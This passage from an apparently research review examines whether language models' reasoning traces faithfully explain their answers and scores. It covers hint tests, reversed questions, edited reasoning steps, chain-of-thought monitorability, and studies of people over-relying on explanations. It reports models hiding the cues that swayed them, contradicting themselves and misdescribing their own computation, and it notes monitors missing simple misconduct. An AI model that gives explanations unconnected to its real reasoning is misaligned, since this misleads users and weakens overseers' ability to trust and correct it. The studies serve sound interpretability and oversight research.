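Marioriyad and colleagues' label swaps on judges are one kind of cue test, in which a researcher adds a cue to the prompt and checks whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this test in 2023. They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that models followed these cues without mentioning them. Young reports that Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet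 acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

Young adapted those six hints for twelve open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. Young counted an answer as influenced if it changed to that option.

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

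Young used two methods to decide whether a trace acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a program searched for telltale words, and a panel of three models judged only the traces where it found none. These are the results for the five hints that added text:

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Acknowledged, word search and panel |
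|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest acknowledgement rate by Sonnet's judgements and the highest by the word search. A trace might mention the professor but present the answer as reached independently. The word search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint may not. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh of twelve by Sonnet's judgements, at 68.3 per cent, and first by the word search, at 98.9 per cent.

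The wording of the hints probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a broader standard for acknowledgement may all have contributed. A rate from a cue test therefore depends on the hints and the judge used.

Some of the answers counted as influenced may also have changed by chance. Young's sixth hint added no text and only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and 186 answers changed to that option. If a similar number of the 650 changes under the "chose this before" hint were due to chance, more than a quarter of those traces had no influence to acknowledge. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt would have given a better estimate of how often answers change by chance.

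The result also depends on which text the researcher reads. A rougher search for key words found references to the hint in 93.0 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's hidden reasoning but in none of its final answers. Across all twelve models, the averages were about 87.5 per cent for hidden reasoning and 28.6 per cent for final answers. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but the prompt only required the models to select an option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning simply because it is short. Even so, GPT-OSS's printed explanations in the goal recognition study may also leave out parts of its hidden reasoning.

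*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that seven models without built-in reasoning, including GPT-4o, rarely mentioned the cues that influenced them. Reasoning models did so more often, but even they seldom disclose the influence of text that researchers insert into their hidden reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 disclosed a plausible inserted thought in 35.3 per cent of cases and an extreme one in 5.1 per cent.

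A cue test can detect only whether a trace omits the cue that the researcher planted. It also works only when the cue misleads the model, which Mayne and colleagues expect to happen less often as models improve. Testing scores partly avoids this problem, because a cue can change a score without changing the top choice. For example, if a note saying that a colleague suspects the goal is "mow" raises that goal's score from 0.2 to 0.35, the trace should mention the note even if another goal still scores highest.

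### Reversing the question

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in the prompts. They asked models pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. A model that gives the same answer to both has contradicted itself.

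In one pair, the first question for Gemini 2.5 Flash was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its reasoning trace placed India in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and it correctly answered "no". The second question was whether the salt flat is south of the river. The model again answered "no", this time with the argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered "no" 99 per cent of the time to the first and 63 per cent to the second. Each argument seems reasonable alone, but the model applied a different standard in each.

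The full test had 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points from an even split.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

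The researchers flagged 13.49 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. The strict thresholds behind these rates exclude milder cases. However, when the researchers collected 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, only 76 per cent of the flagged pairs still qualified on average. They also estimate that about 2 per cent of all pairs remain ambiguous, which is more than the flagged share for several models.

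A contradiction doesn't show what caused it. In about half of the flagged pairs for a typical model, the model changed the facts but kept the same line of argument, for example by giving the same film two release dates. It may have already favoured an answer and chosen a date to suit, or the new wording may have led it to recall a different date and reason faithfully from that. Arcuschin and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because probes found signs of the preference in the models' activations before the reasoning began. In another 18 per cent of pairs, the models kept the facts but switched arguments, which differences in recall can't explain.

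Hard mathematics problems have no natural reversal, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for illogical steps that the model did not acknowledge. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n ≥ 2. The final answer was right, but the examination does not appear in the trace. In a separate conversation, the same model called the step invalid.

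Goal recognition allows two tests similar to reversing a question. One is to ask for the probability that the goal is "mow" or "cow", then for the probability that it is neither. The two answers should add up to one, and the reasons for each should be compatible. The other is to reverse the order of the goals, which should leave each goal's score unchanged. A model can pass both tests and still write unfaithful reasons if its scores depend on the same unstated factor both times. For instance, a fixed preference for short words would give each goal the same score in any order.

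### Changing a reasoning step

If a step in the reasoning matters, changing it should affect the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut traces short after each sentence and had the model answer from what remained. They also put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. For four of the eight sets, the table gives the approximate average share of answers that changed.

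| Questions | Changed after cutting | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (mixed exams) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model depended heavily on its written reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. On logic questions, reasoning often changed its answers but barely improved them. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not increase accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the improvement from reasoning.

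Whether the answer changes is a crude measure of whether a model followed its reasoning, as an example from Lanham and colleagues shows. In the question, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2 per cent. The inserted mistake changed 24 to 20. The model correctly carried this through to 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2 is closer to 6. A model that followed the altered reasoning and then picked the closest option would have given its original answer, and the test would have counted it as ignoring its reasoning.

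Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoid this problem by working out in advance what the answer should change to. Their questions require a chain of two to six lookups among facts about made-up words, and the model writes down each result. For every step, they prepare a different result and make sure the prompt contains the facts needed to continue from it. If the model uses the step, replacing its result should lead to one particular new answer.

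They changed steps in two ways. The first was to edit the text. The second, activation patching, leaves the text alone. They ran the model on an altered problem, saved its activations where it wrote the different result, and substituted them into the original run where it wrote the original result. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| What they changed | Answers that moved to the predicted target |
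|---|---|
| The written step | 88.2% |
| The activations at the step | 76.9% |
| The activations at the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| The activations at a random position | 11.3% |

Most of the written steps clearly carried information to the answer. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, used its steps less as the chains grew longer. Its rate under patching fell from 68.4 per cent for two lookups to 29.7 per cent for six.

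Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness, but this depends on how complete the patches are. Even when they patched the fact that determines the step, 17 per cent of answers failed to reach the target, so a failure doesn't always mean that the model ignored the content. Patching also changes one layer at a time, while a text edit affects them all. Either of these could account for the gap of about 11 points. The predicted target is the more useful part of the design because it separates a model that used the new content from one whose answer the change merely disrupted.

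Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compare what happens inside a model when it answers directly and when it reasons first. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They find the features active in both cases, remove them from the direct answer, and measure the effect:

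Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

Δp measures a drop in probability, so it captures partial effects. Across five models and four datasets, removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability far more than removing random ones. But the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of the size of this effect. Answers with above-median overlap also had an above-median effect 54 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

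A large Δp shows that the model relies on some of the same features whether or not it writes its reasoning out. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence of faithfulness, but it doesn't test the written reasons. They found that some features with a strong effect never appeared in the text. If a feature representing a goal's place in the list supported the answer both with and without written reasoning, Δp would be large even if the trace never mentioned the goal's place.

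Liu and colleagues' measure of unfaithfulness is closer to the text. It is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂), where D₁ is the model's dependence on earlier steps that don't justify the current one and D₂ is its dependence on those that do. But the calculation takes the prompt as given throughout, so it would also miss an unstated cue in the prompt, such as the order of the goals.

### Scores that move by degrees

A score can change by any amount, so it allows a finer test than a multiple-choice answer. If a trace describes one piece of evidence as decisive and another as minor, removing the first should change the score more than removing the second.

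Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, tested scores from 1 to 7 for the quality of teachers' feedback in mathematics lessons. Each language model scored a transcript and, in response to a separate prompt, listed the ten sentences with the most influence on the score. The researchers deleted these one at a time and had the model score the transcript again. Over ten deletions, the average change is:

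average change = (original score − score after ten deletions) / 10

They repeated this with random sentences of similar length for three of the models.

| Model | Change per sentence it named | Change per random sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0174 | −0.0076 |
| Mistral Small | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |

The sentences that Qwen named mattered more than random ones, but deleting all ten lowered its score by an average of only 0.39 points. Mistral's choices were barely distinguishable from random ones. These averages may hide larger effects, because a rise in one transcript cancels a fall in another. It would be better to first ask the model whether each sentence should raise or lower the score, then count how often the score changed as predicted.

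Bueno and colleagues also deleted sentences that SHAP, a statistical method, had identified as important to smaller models trained for the task. Qwen's score then fell by 1.3 to 1.4 points, more than three times as much as when they deleted the sentences Qwen itself had listed. Some difference in how Qwen scored the original and edited transcripts might explain this larger drop, rather than influential sentences missing from Qwen's list, because much of the drop came with the first deletion and lists from three different models produced nearly the same total.

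Before attributing a small shift to an edit, researchers need to know how much the score varies without one. Suppose a goal's score has a standard deviation of 0.08 when the same model receives the same prompt repeatedly. If they average n runs before the edit and n after, the standard error of the difference is:

0.08 × √(2/n)

With one run per condition, the standard error is 0.11, so a real shift of 0.05 would be indistinguishable from noise. With twenty runs per condition, it is about 0.025, half the size of that shift. Nobody has measured run-to-run variation for the goal recognition scores, which come from single runs. Scores may also react to any change in the prompt, so an irrelevant edit provides a second baseline.

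### Auditing a goal recognition answer

A constructed Blocks World problem shows how these tests could work together. The candidates are "raw", "mow", "paw" and "cow", in that order. Block S starts on W, and the other blocks are on the table. The recogniser observes the hand unstack S from W and later stack O on W. The model outputs these scores, with the explanation that clearing W helps with every word but stacking O on W is decisive, because only "mow" and "cow" need it, and they need it equally.

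| Goal | Reported score | Score implied by the trace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "raw" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2. "mow" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3. "paw" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4. "cow" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The total variation distance measures how far apart the two sets of scores are. For reported scores r and implied scores t, it is half the sum of the differences:

TV = ½ Σ |rᵢ − tᵢ| = ½ (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.40) = 0.6

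For the scores to match the reasons, 60 per cent of the probability would have to move. The ranking is also wrong, since "raw" comes first although the stated reasons exclude it. The distance to the nearest acceptable scores would still be 0.5 if the trace allowed "raw" and "paw" a combined score of up to 0.10, which may be a fairer reading of "only" than exactly zero.

So far, this shows only that the scores and reasons are inconsistent. To test whether the decisive action influenced the scores, the auditor removes it and runs the problem again. Editing the explanation would not test this, because the model wrote its scores first. The only action left is clearing W, which by the stated reasons does not favour any goal, so each goal should get 0.25. If the scores followed the reasons, the combined score of "mow" and "cow" should fall from 1.0 to 0.5. The model's original combined score was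 0.40, so the auditor compares the direction and size of the change as well as the final scores.

| Scores after removal, goals 1 to 4 | "Mow" and "cow" combined | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | Stays at 0.40 | The action called decisive had no detectable influence |
| 0.55, 0.15, 0.25, 0.05 | Falls to 0.20 | The action helped both goals, but by 40% of the predicted amount, and something else favours "raw" |
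| 0.20, 0.40, 0.15, 0.25 | Rises to 0.65 | The action counted against the goals it was supposed to support |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Rises to 0.50 | The new scores fit the remaining evidence, but the change went the wrong way |

In the case shown in the last row, an auditor who looked only at the new scores would reach the wrong conclusion. Each result is for scores averaged over enough runs to rule out noise.

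Removing an action also shortens the list and may create a gap that makes the plan look impossible. As a control, the auditor can remove the unstacking of S instead, which should barely change the scores. A better test is to replace "stack O on W" with "stack A on W", which keeps the length the same and gives a predicted target. By the same reasoning, "raw" and "paw" should now get 0.50 each. If "raw" stayed at 0.40 and "mow" at 0.30, the model would not be using the action as it described.

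The reported scores also fall steadily from the first goal to the last, so the order of the list is an obvious possible explanation. The auditor can test this by reversing the list. If "cow" then gets 0.40 and "raw" gets 0.10, position explains the original scores much better than anything in the trace.

Repeating the audit on many problems at each level of observability would give the figure that Gusmão and colleagues' study lacks:

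mismatch rate = traces whose distance from the reported scores exceeds a set limit / traces that imply definite scores

The auditors should choose the limit in advance, and at least two people should work out the implied scores without seeing the reported ones. Auditors should separately count traces too vague to imply any scores, because leaving them out would favour models that write vague traces. With the benchmark's 429 problems at each level below full observability, a mismatch rate of 30 per cent would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more because some problems come from the same plan. At full observability, with 163 problems, the margin would be about 7 points. The removal test needs repeated runs and much more computation, so auditors could apply it to a random sample from each level. They could then report separately how often the decisive action changed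 the scores and how often it changed them in the right direction.

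## What mismatches imply for trusting explanations

Few people who receive a score will check the reasoning trace by running the prompt twenty more times with one action removed. They must decide without that test how much the trace should add to their trust in the score. Researchers who accept much of the same evidence about unfaithful traces still disagree about this, largely because they want traces for different purposes.

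### The case against treating a trace as an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a reasoning trace does not explain a model's output unless someone has checked it by other means. They set four requirements for a faithful trace. Changing a step should affect the conclusion (causal relevance), and the conclusion should depend only on the stated steps (causal dependence). The trace should disclose every critical cause (completeness), and its reasoning should be valid by the standards of its field (soundness).

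Barez and colleagues call all four properties, including soundness, jointly necessary, even though they accept that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully. This makes soundness an odd requirement, and for scores it is better to leave it out. When GPT-4o misread the list of goals and scored them all equally, its explanation was unsound, but it may have been an accurate account of the mistake.

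Barez and colleagues also sort failures by what a reader can still learn from the trace. If a hint drives the answer but the trace argues for it on other grounds, they call the trace actively misleading. If a model corrects an error without mentioning it, the answer may be right although the written steps are wrong. If a model takes an internal shortcut, they consider the trace incomplete but not false, and useful once someone has validated it. In one of their examples, though, the model's account seems false, not just incomplete. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using internal features that work like a lookup table, but when researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying.

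To estimate how often researchers rely on traces, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers, the latest from June 2025, whose abstracts mention chain of thought. They used GPT-4o to sort the papers, based on extracts, into five levels, from no claim about interpretability to reliance on traces for safety. GPT-4o placed 21.7 per cent in the top two levels, where a paper's method or safety argument would fail if the traces were unfaithful. These included 14 of 35 medical papers, 14 of 37 on autonomous robots, and 3 of 13 on law and finance.

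The figures depend heavily on the categories. In the 2025 version of the paper, Barez and colleagues used three broader categories and counted 24.4 per cent overall, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous vehicles. They also classified 100 papers by hand for that version, and their labels matched GPT-4o's on 83. The counts for single fields are also small. But even if the true rate were half as high, about a hundred of these papers would rest on an assumption that often fails.

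### Informative traces that leave things out

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a more hopeful view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad that a model uses for hard tasks, and asking whether it contains enough information to detect the behaviour of interest. A trace can contain enough even if it omits some of the model's reasoning.

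METR gave three models mathematical problems that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers that a model was very unlikely to guess, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to puzzles that took several steps to decode. The researchers also asked each model to decode the clues immediately and output nothing else, and they counted a clue as needing written reasoning if the model succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time.

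They also relaxed the standard of faithfulness, so that a trace passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in decoding it. If the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", a trace that multiplies 8 by 2, adds 7 and attributes the idea to a dream would pass, even though it gives a false source.

METR found only three plausibly unfaithful traces among 21,272 responses with clues that needed reasoning. The researchers reviewed by hand only the traces that a judge model, OpenAI's o3, had marked as unfaithful, so the count leaves out any unfaithful traces that o3 wrongly passed. Traces were often unfaithful when the clues were simple.

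In a separate test, o3 read the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the prompt, which might have contained a clue. It correctly classified 99.3 per cent of the responses that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that did not. It did almost as well with simple clues, probably because a model that has copied the answer to a hard problem has no valid derivation to show. The problems without clues were also easier, which METR acknowledges may have helped o3 tell the two groups apart.

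METR does not extend its conclusion to simple behaviour. It expects that a trace may not reveal that a model considered a protected characteristic when reviewing a CV, or that it told users what they wanted to hear. Many influences on scores are similarly simple. A judge can prefer a story with a recent date without a long calculation, and the judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested on stories almost never mentioned the date.

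### Which scores need written reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why models have to write out some of their reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers, and information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. If a calculation has more dependent steps than the layers can handle, the model has to write an intermediate result into the text and read it back in. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a tendency to reason aloud, which a model could lose.

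Many goal recognition scores probably need no written reasoning. GPT-4o wrote its scores first and still solved every problem in Campus, the easiest domain. Longer lists of goals require more comparisons, but a model may be able to make many of them in parallel. Long plans are harder, because the position of a block after forty moves can depend on every earlier move. On the long complete plans in Dock-Worker Robots, GPT-4o did no better than guessing. We would expect this if the task requires written reasoning before the scores, which the prompt didn't allow, but GPT-4o might have failed even with it.

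The argument from necessity also applies only to correct answers. METR could infer that a model had decoded the clue because it produced the right number out of a huge range. A score of 0.4 doesn't support the same inference, because a model can write it beside any goal without working it out. METR's result therefore gives the least assurance about wrong scores, which users most need to catch.

Even in a long problem, the model may need to write out only some of the steps. It may have to record where the blocks end up, but once the final tower is in the text, turning it into scores is a short step. The order of the candidate goals could affect that step without appearing in the trace.

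A developer could adapt METR's check by asking the model for scores immediately, asking again after it has reasoned, and comparing the two sets. Gemma 4 31B's answers in the protein task changed a lot when it reasoned first, so the written calculation mattered. If the two sets of scores barely differed, the trace might still be accurate, but the developer couldn't infer that from the task's difficulty.

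Korbak and colleagues call the readability of reasoning fragile. More reinforcement learning that rewards only results could make the text drift away from ordinary language, and new designs could let models reason without text. Training that rewards reasoning for looking good could also weaken its connection to the answer. This risk matters most for explanations of scores. Developers can avoid directly rewarding hidden reasoning for how it looks, but a visible rationale is part of the answer, which they train to look helpful. If customers complain about an automated grader's rationales, the company might improve the rationales without changing the grades.

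These positions conflict less than they seem to. Barez and colleagues recommend keeping traces for communication and monitoring, and METR also finds many traces unfaithful by a strict standard. The warning from Barez and colleagues fully applies when a model gives a likelihood over a handful of goals. For a long plan, METR's result is a good reason to read the steps that track the blocks, but it provides little evidence about how the model converted the final arrangement into numbers.

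### How explanations affect reliance on wrong answers

A number can mislead people even when no explanation comes with it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested category on a standard scale. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, so these figures may not apply in real clinics.

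A fluent explanation can make readers less inclined to look further into an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers from a fictional model. When the answers had no links to sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent and confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. The share of people likely to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3 to 27.6 per cent.

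Explanations also raised agreement with right answers, from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent. By these figures, they would improve people's overall accuracy if the model was right more than about 30 per cent of the time. Explanations can therefore help on average even if they make people more likely to accept a particular wrong answer.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). Five groups of 25 people judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to science and mathematics problems that most participants could not solve. Half the answers were wrong.

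| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Post-hoc case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Post-hoc case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

These figures do not establish Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, and the two-sided one lowered it by about 7. With only about a hundred judgements of wrong answers per group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

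The last column, which records how often people found an explanation helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, gives clearer evidence. The one-sided explanations scored highest, although a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written them after the fact. The text that DeepSeek-R1 generated before answering scored lowest. People's sense of understanding was therefore a poor guide to where an explanation came from.

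Explanations can also help people catch errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, a law school entrance exam, with AI predictions that were right 60 per cent of the time. When the prediction was wrong, people who saw only the prediction answered correctly 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.5 per cent for those who also saw a model's explanation. Across all questions, accuracy was 48.5 per cent without the explanation and 72.5 per cent with it. In an experiment with visual puzzles, however, explanations increased people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

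One likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) similarly summarises earlier research as showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Readers can easily check a claim that only two candidate words need O on W, but they can't easily check whether this evidence justifies a score of 0.4 unless the explanation includes a rule for turning evidence into scores.

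Readers also notice some flaws more easily than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral question and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. People reported one in 69.0 per cent of cases with a contradiction but only 39.4 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5 per cent of cases with sound reasoning. Some people may have noticed a gap without considering it a factual or logical error. Those who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as those who read sound reasoning. People reported errors less often when the wording was confident (40.5 per cent) than when it was hedged (50.4 per cent).

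A visible contradiction can therefore protect readers from trusting a wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it did not, though only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians did not rank a system's output first in 49 of the 50 cases where they rejected its reasoning as circular or invented. GPT-4o's explanation for "mow" is less dangerous than a consistent one, because a careful reader can see that its reasons rule the word out. Training that only removed such contradictions could leave the scores just as wrong and make them harder to question.

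### Which mismatches matter for each use

| Use of the trace | Harmful mismatch | Tolerable mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one decision | True reasons that do not justify so high or low a score | Sound reasons that differ from the model's own route |
| Contesting a grade | An unstated cause, such as a label on the text | An open contradiction, which gives grounds for an appeal |
| Debugging a recogniser | Plausible reasons that did not produce the score | A contradiction that helps locate the fault |
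| Watching for misconduct | Omission of the signs of misconduct | Skipped steps or arithmetic that does not fit the score |

A person checking one decision mainly needs sound reasons. In the 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues discuss a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases but explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can compare the textbook reasons with the patient's symptoms, so the explanation is useful even though it is unfaithful. They object that such explanations encourage too much trust and can hide systematic bias. People also often avoid the effort of checking. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work.

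A student contesting a grade needs to know what lowered it. If a judge marked an essay down because of a label describing its author as uneducated, the student could answer every listed criticism and the grade might not change. If the judge doesn't state how many points it deducted for each error, the student can't dispute how heavily an error was weighted. A contradiction between the comments and the grade is much easier to challenge.

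For debugging, an accurate account of bad reasoning is more useful than a sound argument written to fit the result. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while its trace reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the trace would look for the fault in detection rather than classification. In goal recognition, GPT-4o's false claim that no goal mentioned D on the table suggests checking how it processed the list. If a score actually came from the goal's position, an explanation that cited real evidence for it would mislead the developer.

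Long traces are also hard to search for faults. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) found that 18 users understood traces better when software arranged them into phases with summaries. But they do not claim that the traces describe the model's internal process, so a developer would still need to alter a suspected cause and check whether the score changes.

Someone watching for misconduct can accept many gaps in a trace as long as the signs of misconduct remain in the text. False alarms are harder to avoid. Suppose one response in a hundred involves misconduct and a monitor is as accurate as METR's detector. In 10,000 responses, it would flag 99 of the 100 bad ones and about 376 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct. As Korbak and colleagues point out, a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the system can easily generate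 another response. A trace without warning signs is weak evidence of good conduct when the misconduct is simple enough to need no written planning, such as a grader quietly favouring one company's products.

### What a user can conclude

A match between reasons and score shows that the score is defensible if the reasons are true. It is weak evidence that the reasons produced the score whenever models are good at justifying scores they reached in other ways. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance beforehand that the reasons produced the score. Suppose also that the text and score match 95 per cent of the time if they did, and 80 per cent of the time if they did not. A match then raises the probability from 50 to only 54 per cent, whereas a mismatch lowers it to 20 per cent.

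A number that matches the reasoning is stronger evidence of faithfulness when it would be hard to reach without that reasoning. If a model works through Bayes' rule and arrives at the correct probability to three decimal places, the calculation probably produced the number. A match is weaker evidence when the model lists two clues and reports 0.7, because the clues would fit 0.6 or 0.8 just as well.

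A mismatch means that the text doesn't account for the score, but it doesn't show which is wrong. In GPT-5.4's contradictory answer about "paw", the reasons were a better guide than the score because they had narrowed the goals to a small group that included the true one. In other cases, a model may correct a written error without mentioning it and give the right answer. A user can check the reasons against the evidence and work out what score they support. Asking the model to explain the mismatch only produces another explanation written after the score.

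A trace that comes after the score is best read as an argument for that score. The argument may be sound, and it may even summarise hidden reasoning accurately, but a user who cannot see that reasoning cannot tell whether it does. As a precaution, users can roughly estimate the scores before reading the model's answer. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. For goal recognition, users could simply read the list of actions and write down which goals those actions favour.
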